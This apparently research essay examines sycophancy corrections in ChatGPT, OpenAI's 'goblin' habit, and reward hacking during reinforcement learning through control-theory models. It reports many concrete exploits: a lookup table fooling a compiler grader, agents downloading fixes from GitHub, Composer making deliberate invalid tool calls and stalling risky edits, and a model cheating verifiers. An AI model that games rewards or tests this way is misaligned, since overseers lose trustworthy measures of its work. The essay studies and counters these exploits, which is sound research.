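The prompts took effect at once, so delay cannot explain the coldness in the second row. It came from a strong correction for sycophancy that also reduced warmth. Pulipaka and colleagues tuned the last prompt against their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. Still, its results show that a model can become much less sycophantic without becoming colder. OpenAI describes a reward against sycophancy in GPT-5's training but no matching reward for warmth, so it is plausible that this training had a similar side effect.

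### Three rival explanations

Users may want different things. Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations to AI developers, had 490 people hold 850 conversations about personal topics and compare answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5 without knowing which was which. They preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, and called the rest a tie. If users were evenly divided and the conversations were independent, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in eight. The raters saw sycophancy problems in 9% of GPT-4o's answers and 2% of GPT-5's, but some liked GPT-4o's warmer style anyway.

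A nearly even split is more likely if the public is divided than if everyone finds the model too cold. However, each person rated fewer than two conversations on average, so the split could reflect differences between topics as much as differences between people. OpenAI had already acknowledged in April that one default personality could not suit 500 million weekly users. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called customization "the real solution" on the day of the August change.

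The target may also have moved. OpenAI changed its guidelines on tone on 12 September, four weeks after making GPT-5 warmer, when it expanded its principles for the default personality. Users' standards could also have shifted if months with GPT-4o had made its tone feel normal. OpenAI's written guidelines already discouraged sycophancy before the April update, so that part of the target stayed the same.

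Finally, people were judging a different model, GPT-5, which changed the length of answers and much else besides tone. On launch day, the system that chose between its faster and slower versions also broke, and Altman admitted in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that this made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* stresses how attached people can become to a model. Someone who had just lost a favourite might have disliked any replacement.

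Different measurements would separate these explanations:

| Explanation | Measurement that would test it | Published? |
|---|---|---|
| Late correction | Warmth of every version on one scale, with the age of the evidence behind each change | No |
| Side effect of cutting sycophancy | Warmth of GPT-5 trained with and without the sycophancy reward | No |
| Users differ | Repeated blind ratings by the same people at several levels of warmth | Only Surge AI's single comparison |
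| Target moved | The same saved answers, rated in April and again in August | No |
| Different model | Blind ratings of GPT-5 before and after the change of 15 August | No |

On present evidence, a side effect combined with differing tastes explains the August complaints better than delay does. Two later changes are a clearer candidate for overcorrection because they involved only one model. On 22 January 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant "more conversational", and 19 days later it made the model "more measured and grounded in tone". That could be a correction followed by its reversal, but a measured tone can also be conversational, and the notes include no measurements for either change.

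### Sycophancy in 2026

Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight models with the baseline prompt and found them sycophantic in 26% to 64% of scenarios, depending on the model. These rates are not comparable with OpenAI's scores for GPT-5, because the scenarios were designed to provoke sycophancy. The timing of the failures is more informative, since 94% came after the model's first reply. With a fixed set of test messages, like the one OpenAI used for GPT-5, testers can't adjust the pressure in response to the model's last answer.

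OpenAI's explanation of the April update focused on rewards, but other stages of training also contribute to sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in 13 openly available models at different stages. Even models with no training as assistants deferred to a claim in the prompt. Those models largely did not drop a stated answer when the user objected, but every model with later training showed this behaviour.

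*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) found that emotional validation and indirect answers increased sharply when developers first trained a model on example answers, before any optimization for human preferences. It also found high rates of giving way to objections in models without assistant training, which seems to contradict Yao and colleagues. However, its test counts any change of answer after an objection, according to Pulipaka and colleagues, so a model that changes its answers erratically could also score high. If these findings hold for ChatGPT, removing the thumbs-up reward would correct only part of its sycophancy.

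### Goblins in GPT-5.5

Another fault in ChatGPT's style shows the effect of a long correction delay more clearly. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the model's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors to a reward for the optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score answers containing either word above answers to the same problem that contained neither.

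OpenAI first saw the pattern in November 2025, while investigating complaints that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since that model's launch, but the level did not look alarming. After the launch of GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026, a larger rise prompted a second analysis. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin", making the word about 78 times as frequent per answer as in the rest of ChatGPT's output. Diagnosis therefore came at least three months after the first sighting.

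By then the habit had spread beyond the Nerdy prompt. During training, the use of creature words grew at nearly the same relative rate without the prompt as with it. OpenAI suspects that a feedback loop contributed, in which developers trained the model on its own answers, reinforcing the habit.

In March OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward from training, and filtered out training examples with creature words. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone knew the cause, so the correction came too late for it, as it would for water already in the tank's pipe. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4, although it never had the Nerdy personality.

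Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that OpenAI fell back on a prompt, which told GPT-5.5 in the Codex coding agent twice not to mention goblins, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. If OpenAI keeps that instruction for a later model trained on the filtered data, the prompt and the training will both correct the same behaviour. The excess correction would do little harm here because nobody would mind an assistant mentioning too few goblins, whereas users quickly noticed when GPT-5 had too little warmth.

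## How an adapting optimizer departs from the delayed-controller model

The goblin habit was still the same fault when OpenAI corrected it months later, but an exploit may change sooner. Once developers block it, training favours whatever else scores well, and the policy may be using a different exploit by the next audit. The stability limits for the water tank do not cover this case because they assume that the controlled system does not change, that disturbances do not depend on the correction, and that the measurement keeps its meaning.

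### How a searching policy breaks the assumptions

A given change at the tank's valve always has the same effect on the inflow, so an engineer can measure the response once and calculate a safe gain. A patch can lose its effect as the optimizer adapts. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in teams of agents, and one task was to write a C compiler. The grader renamed the variables and changed the spacing in its test programs to catch submissions that only looked up stored answers. One agent built a table that ignored names and spacing. It matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best honest compiler scored 289. Renaming more variables would have achieved nothing, so this patch's gain had dropped to zero. When Zarov and colleagues altered the code more deeply, the table failed on 98.6% of the programs.

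Disturbances can also depend on the correction. Closing the valve doesn't cause more liquid to be poured into the tank, but a patch can prompt the next exploit. In another set of tasks, agents had to repair old versions of real software, and the version history supplied with each task contained the published fix. Zarov and colleagues removed that part of the history. In a later audit, agents in 24 of 66 sessions downloaded the code or the fix from GitHub instead. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest. GitHub had been available all along, but removing the fix from the history gave agents more reason to use it.

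An adapting optimizer can make a measurement misleading even when no one changes how it is calculated. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the software company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on users' responses. Cursor at first discarded any attempt that contained an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose a policy solves 70 of 100 tasks and makes invalid calls on 20 of the 30 it fails. Discarding those 20 attempts raises its measured success rate from 70% to 87.5%, although it solves no more tasks.

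Rewards in other training runs were also uncertain evidence that an agent had solved the task properly. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that agents used leaked solutions in 12.33% of their attempts at one group of coding tasks, but in 42.84% of those that earned a reward. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), 19.4% of 873 training examples contained code that passed its tests but behaved differently from the real fix on a case described in the task. Training against a detector can favour exploits that the detector misses.

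### A backlog instead of an oscillation

An alternative model treats exploits as separate faults, each of which stays live until developers repair it. The model and its numbers are an illustration, not a published finding. If new exploits appear at a rate $r$ and developers take time $T$ to repair each one, an average of $rT$ exploits are live at once. For example, if two exploits appear each week and each takes three weeks to repair, an average of six are live.

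Now suppose that each patch opens $q$ new exploits on average. The total arrival rate $\lambda$ includes these, so in a steady state $\lambda = r + q\lambda$, and

$$\text{live exploits} = \lambda T = \frac{rT}{1-q}$$

| New exploits per patch, $q$ | Live exploits at $r = 2$ a week, $T = 3$ weeks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 |
| 0.25 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 12 |
| 0.75 | 24 |
| 0.9 | 60 |
| 1 or more | No steady state |

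Halving the repair time halves every number in the table. At $q = 0.9$, the backlog would fall from 60 to 30. Better patches that lowered $q$ to 0.5 would instead reduce it from 60 to 12.

Delay makes this backlog larger but does not make it oscillate. With no exploits at the start and $q = 0.5$, the backlog reaches 6 after three weeks, 9 after six and 10.5 after nine, and it approaches 12 without passing it. Patches in this model cannot overshoot a target, because each exploit is either live or repaired.

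When $q$ is 1, each repair closes one exploit and opens another, so the backlog grows by two a week however quickly the team works. When $q$ is above 1, faster repair makes the backlog grow faster, because the team opens new exploits sooner. In proportional control of the tank, by contrast, a shorter delay always makes the loop more stable.

A team with limited staff falls behind at a lower $q$. If it can complete at most five repairs a week, the total arrival rate $r/(1-q)$ must stay below five. With two new exploits a week from other causes ($r = 2$), $q$ must be below 0.6. Above that, exploits wait longer and longer for repair. Oscillation could return if managers assigned staff according to an old count of the backlog, but it would be in staffing levels, much as stock oscillates in the beer game.

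### Retraining on data that respond to the model

The convergence condition that Wolf and colleagues' experiment generally did not meet comes from *Performative Prediction*. That paper covers a case between the tank and a searching policy, in which each new model changes the data that the next one learns from, but only by a limited amount. For example, a bank that rates an applicant as risky may charge more interest, which makes the applicant more likely to default.

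Let $\theta$ be the model's parameters. The strength of the response, $\epsilon$, is the furthest the data can move for each unit of change in $\theta$. The distance between two sets of data is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other. The constant $\gamma$ describes how sharply the training loss curves around its minimum, and $\beta$ limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes with the parameters or the data. Refitting two models, each on the data it produces, multiplies the difference between them by at most $\epsilon\beta/\gamma$. Retraining therefore converges to a single resting point if this ratio is below 1, which is the condition $\epsilon < \gamma/\beta$ given earlier.

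*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) restates the result that, after $t$ rounds, the remaining distance from that point is at most $(\epsilon\beta/\gamma)^t$ times the original. This bound guarantees that 99% of the error is gone after seven rounds if the ratio $\epsilon\beta/\gamma$ is 0.5, and after 44 rounds if it is 0.9. If the ratio is 1 or above, retraining sometimes fails to converge.

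*Performative Prediction* illustrates this with a biased coin whose chance of heads depends on the prediction. Let a feature $X$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and suppose the model predicts a chance of $\tfrac12 + \theta X$ while the true chance is $\tfrac12 + 0.2X + 0.25\,\theta X$. Refitting the model to the results gives

$$\theta_{k+1} = 0.2 + 0.25\,\theta_k$$

Starting from zero, $\theta$ goes to 0.2, 0.25 and 0.2625, and settles at about 0.267. When $X$ is $+1$, the model then predicts heads 76.7% of the time, which is how often heads comes up. But a $\theta$ of 0.4 would give a smaller average squared error, 0.170 instead of 0.179, because it would make the coin more predictable. Retraining does not find this value because each refit treats the data as fixed.

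If the data respond abruptly, there may be no resting point. For example, if the outcome is always 1 when the model predicts less than one half and always 0 otherwise, the refitted predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever. Retraining twice as often shortens this cycle in calendar time but does not end it.

A policy that searches for reward can respond just as abruptly. Suppose copying test answers scores 0.80 and deleting difficult tests scores 0.79. A patch that lowers the score for copying by 0.02 could switch every output from copying answers to deleting tests. If an arbitrarily small change in the reward can cause such a jump, no finite $\epsilon$ describes it, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

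Some data that do not respond to the model make convergence easier. If at least a share $\alpha$ of the data is fixed, *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) relaxes the condition to

$$\epsilon < \frac{\gamma}{(1-\alpha)\,\beta}$$

If half of the data is fixed, retraining can remain stable with twice the response. Developers could apply this by keeping some comparisons that do not come from the current policy, though these may not cover its latest exploits.

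*Performative Prediction* simulates credit scoring in which applicants change features such as their number of open credit lines without becoming more likely to repay. The easier those changes are to make, the larger $\epsilon$ is. By analogy, a patch that makes an exploit more laborious could help retraining settle even if it doesn't remove the exploit.

### The Lucas critique

Economists call the general problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas. A relationship in past data may break down when a government bases its policy on it, because people adjust to the new policy. For example, a government might notice that unemployment tends to be low when inflation is high, and decide to allow more inflation to create jobs. Once workers and firms expect prices to rise faster, they adjust their wages and prices accordingly, and the jobs may not appear.

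Records of past patches have the same weakness, because training will adapt the policy to the new reward. If a policy never read the answer key during a run that heavily penalized reading it, the records of that run do not show that developers can safely remove the penalty. Similarly, if earlier patches halved an exploit within 200 training steps, a team that now chooses patches in a different way cannot assume that its next patch will do the same.

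The critique led many economists to base their models on how people make decisions instead of only on past aggregate data. The nearest equivalent for a proxy reward is probably the trial policy suggested earlier as a forecast, because its behaviour can adapt to the candidate reward.

### Adaptive control and the Rohrs counterexample

Much of control engineering deals with changing or poorly known systems. An adaptive controller estimates the system's response while it runs and adjusts its own settings. A robust controller keeps fixed settings that work for every system within a stated range. Control theory therefore extends beyond the tank's limits, which are its simplest results.

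However, adaptive control has a well-known weakness in that the loop can become unstable. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) explains that the basic methods assume a known delay, an upper limit on the system's complexity, and a known direction of response. It cites several published examples, including one by Rohrs and colleagues from 1981, in which behaviour missing from the controller's model or a particular kind of disturbance made an adaptive loop unstable.

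A calculation shows how an omission can cause this. Suppose the controller's model of a system has the factor $2/(s+1)$, which describes a response that builds up over about a second. In the model, a proportional loop is stable at every positive gain $K$. The real system also contains a fast component with the factor $229/(s^2+30s+229)$, which adds a lag of about 0.13 seconds to slow signals. The real loop's stability depends on the equation

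$$s^3 + 31s^2 + 259s + 229 + 458K = 0$$

For the closed loop to be stable, all solutions of its characteristic equation must have negative real parts. This happens only if $229 + 458K$ is below $31 \times 259$, so the gain $K$ has to stay below about 17. An adaptive controller that raises its gain whenever an error remains has no such limit in its model, so a persistent disturbance could maintain the error and drive the gain past 17.

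Engineers responded to Rohrs's example by restricting how far a controller can adapt. One such method, projection, confines the adjustable settings to a preset range. Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, proved that projection keeps a simple adaptive loop bounded for a class of unmodeled dynamics that includes Rohrs's. The error then cannot grow without limit, but it may not shrink to zero.

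Guarantees for more general systems are often weak. *Robust Online Control with Model Misspecification* (2021) notes that an early general solution had negligible robustness because its bounds grew very quickly with uncertainty about the system. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) proves stability when the unmodeled part of the system is small enough. A larger neural network model may leave less of the system unmodeled, but it may also reduce how much unmodeled behavior the controller can tolerate.

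Exploits are harder still, because optimization selects for behaviour that the proxy scores wrongly. Robust control can handle the worst case within a stated range, but developers would have to state a range that included exploits nobody had seen. An automated search can add to the list of known exploits, but it cannot show that the list is complete. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes an agent that looked for ways to cheat in software-repair tasks and found many that the developers had not observed in training and that their cleanup procedures did not cover.

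If a penalty rises automatically until audits find no exploits, a few false alarms could keep it rising, much as the controller's gain drifts upward in Rohrs's counterexample. Developers should set a ceiling on the penalty in advance, as projection does for a controller's gain.

### Tests that separate the models

The models make different predictions about what happens when developers change the delay or strength of their corrections:

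| Change or observation | Delayed controller | Backlog of exploits | Retraining on responsive data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the delay or retraining interval | Shorter cycles and greater stability | Half as many live exploits if $q$ is below 1, and no cycle | Shorter cycles, but the same growth or decay per round |
| Halve the strength of each correction | Smaller swings | More exploits survive their patches | Smaller swings |
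| Faults found after a correction | The same trait, too strong and then too weak | Mostly new exploits | The same trait, settling or alternating |

Cycles become shorter both with a delayed controller and with retraining on responsive data, so to tell the two apart an experimenter would also have to check whether the swings die out faster per round. Lower gain can calm the swings in both cases. In the earlier illustration, each new reward model had an error $-1.5$ times the last. Moving only halfway to the new fit would change that factor to $-0.25$, and the swings would quickly disappear. If an error grows by itself, however, the gain must stay above the growth rate, or the correction will be too weak to stop the growth.

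Cursor's Composer model found at least two ways to exploit its reward even though the feedback delay was short. Jackson and colleagues can release a new version every five hours, and users typically respond within an hour of a suggested edit. The first exploit involved invalid tool calls. Later, the model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. The editing rate fell until monitoring caught the problem and the team changed the reward. They do not report that the rate then rose too high, nor do they say how long the fix took.

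The editing rate would suit a proper test of the delayed-controller model because it can be too low or too high. Cursor expects future agents to work for hours before users respond, which would lengthen the feedback delay. If the model is right, the editing rate should then be more likely to swing after a correction of the same strength.

Two experiments with stronger penalties gave different results, and neither resembles a loop that becomes stable when its gain falls. In *Countdown-Code*, a fixed penalty for each detected exploit kept the exploit rate below 20% and let the true reward recover. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* instead scaled the penalties already written into simulated regulations, from zero to 20 times their normal size. Larger penalties delayed the first loophole, but the policy still found most of the known ones. The results probably differ because the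 *Countdown-Code* penalty applied directly to the exploit, whereas the policy could use loopholes to avoid the penalties in the regulations.

*Maco-RL* reports that the reward in one environment repeatedly collapsed, partly because the grader penalized invalid tool use too lightly. The collapses looked like an oscillation, but they ended after a stricter correction. The developers strengthened the checks, shortened the attempts and gave malformed calls a reward of zero, and training then remained stable from step 170 to step 270. A faulty measurement explains this better than excessive gain does, though the developers made several changes at once.

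The best evidence concerns whether old exploits return or new ones appear. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, the developers patched each successful loophole before the next training iteration, so slow repair cannot explain later ones. In the 100-round run mentioned earlier, the policies found 219 loopholes across five environments, and the developers added 198 patches. An environment based on airline tickets produced 65 of the loopholes, and one based on basketball salary limits produced 12. The later loopholes were mostly less profitable.

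These counts do not give a value for $q$, because the policies might have found many of the loopholes without the patches. The same is true of the 305 fixes that Zarov and colleagues made across 114 sets of environment code, with an audit every one to three days. To estimate $q$, developers could train copies of a policy with and without a patch and count the exploits that appear only with the patch.

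Other experiments suggest that the supply of new exploits can shrink. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), Zeng, Zhong and colleagues had a single model alternately attack a verifier and repair it. Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, at first succeeded in 69.9% of its attempts to cheat on 102 tasks. Isolating the verifier from the agent's workspace lowered this to 30.1%, and the rounds of repair then lowered it to 12.1%. A single repair based on attacks collected beforehand left the rate at 18.6% or more, so searching for new attacks after each repair helped. But when Opus 5 could read the verifier's code, it still succeeded in 63.1% of attempts after all the repairs.

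*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) trained a policy to find bad answers that a reward model scored highly, added those answers to the reward model's training data and repeated the process. After two rounds the attack no longer worked. This result covers only one method of attack, and the paper notes that the method would miss answers that all its reward models overrated. Adding more than about 1,000 of the bad answers also made the final policy worse, perhaps because they were too alike. This harm comes from correcting too strongly and does not depend on delay.

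Whether an exploit counts as new depends on how developers describe it. For example, downloading a fix from GitHub is a new way to get the same copied answer. In the simulated regulations for drug patents and credit cards, later strategies kept the old mechanism but followed the wording of the patches more closely. Zarov and colleagues therefore recommend patches that address the underlying property, such as whether a program is written from scratch, instead of one way of violating it, and such patches should lower $q$.

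*StoreBench* (2026), a simulated online shop for testing agents, has a procedure that could help distinguish returning exploits from new ones. Its developers write a test for every exploit they close and rerun all the tests at each later calibration. If an old test fails, a known exploit has returned. If every old test passes but an independent audit finds cheating, the exploit is new, or at least different enough that the tests miss it. A team that recorded these results with the date and strength of each patch could compare all three models on the same training run.
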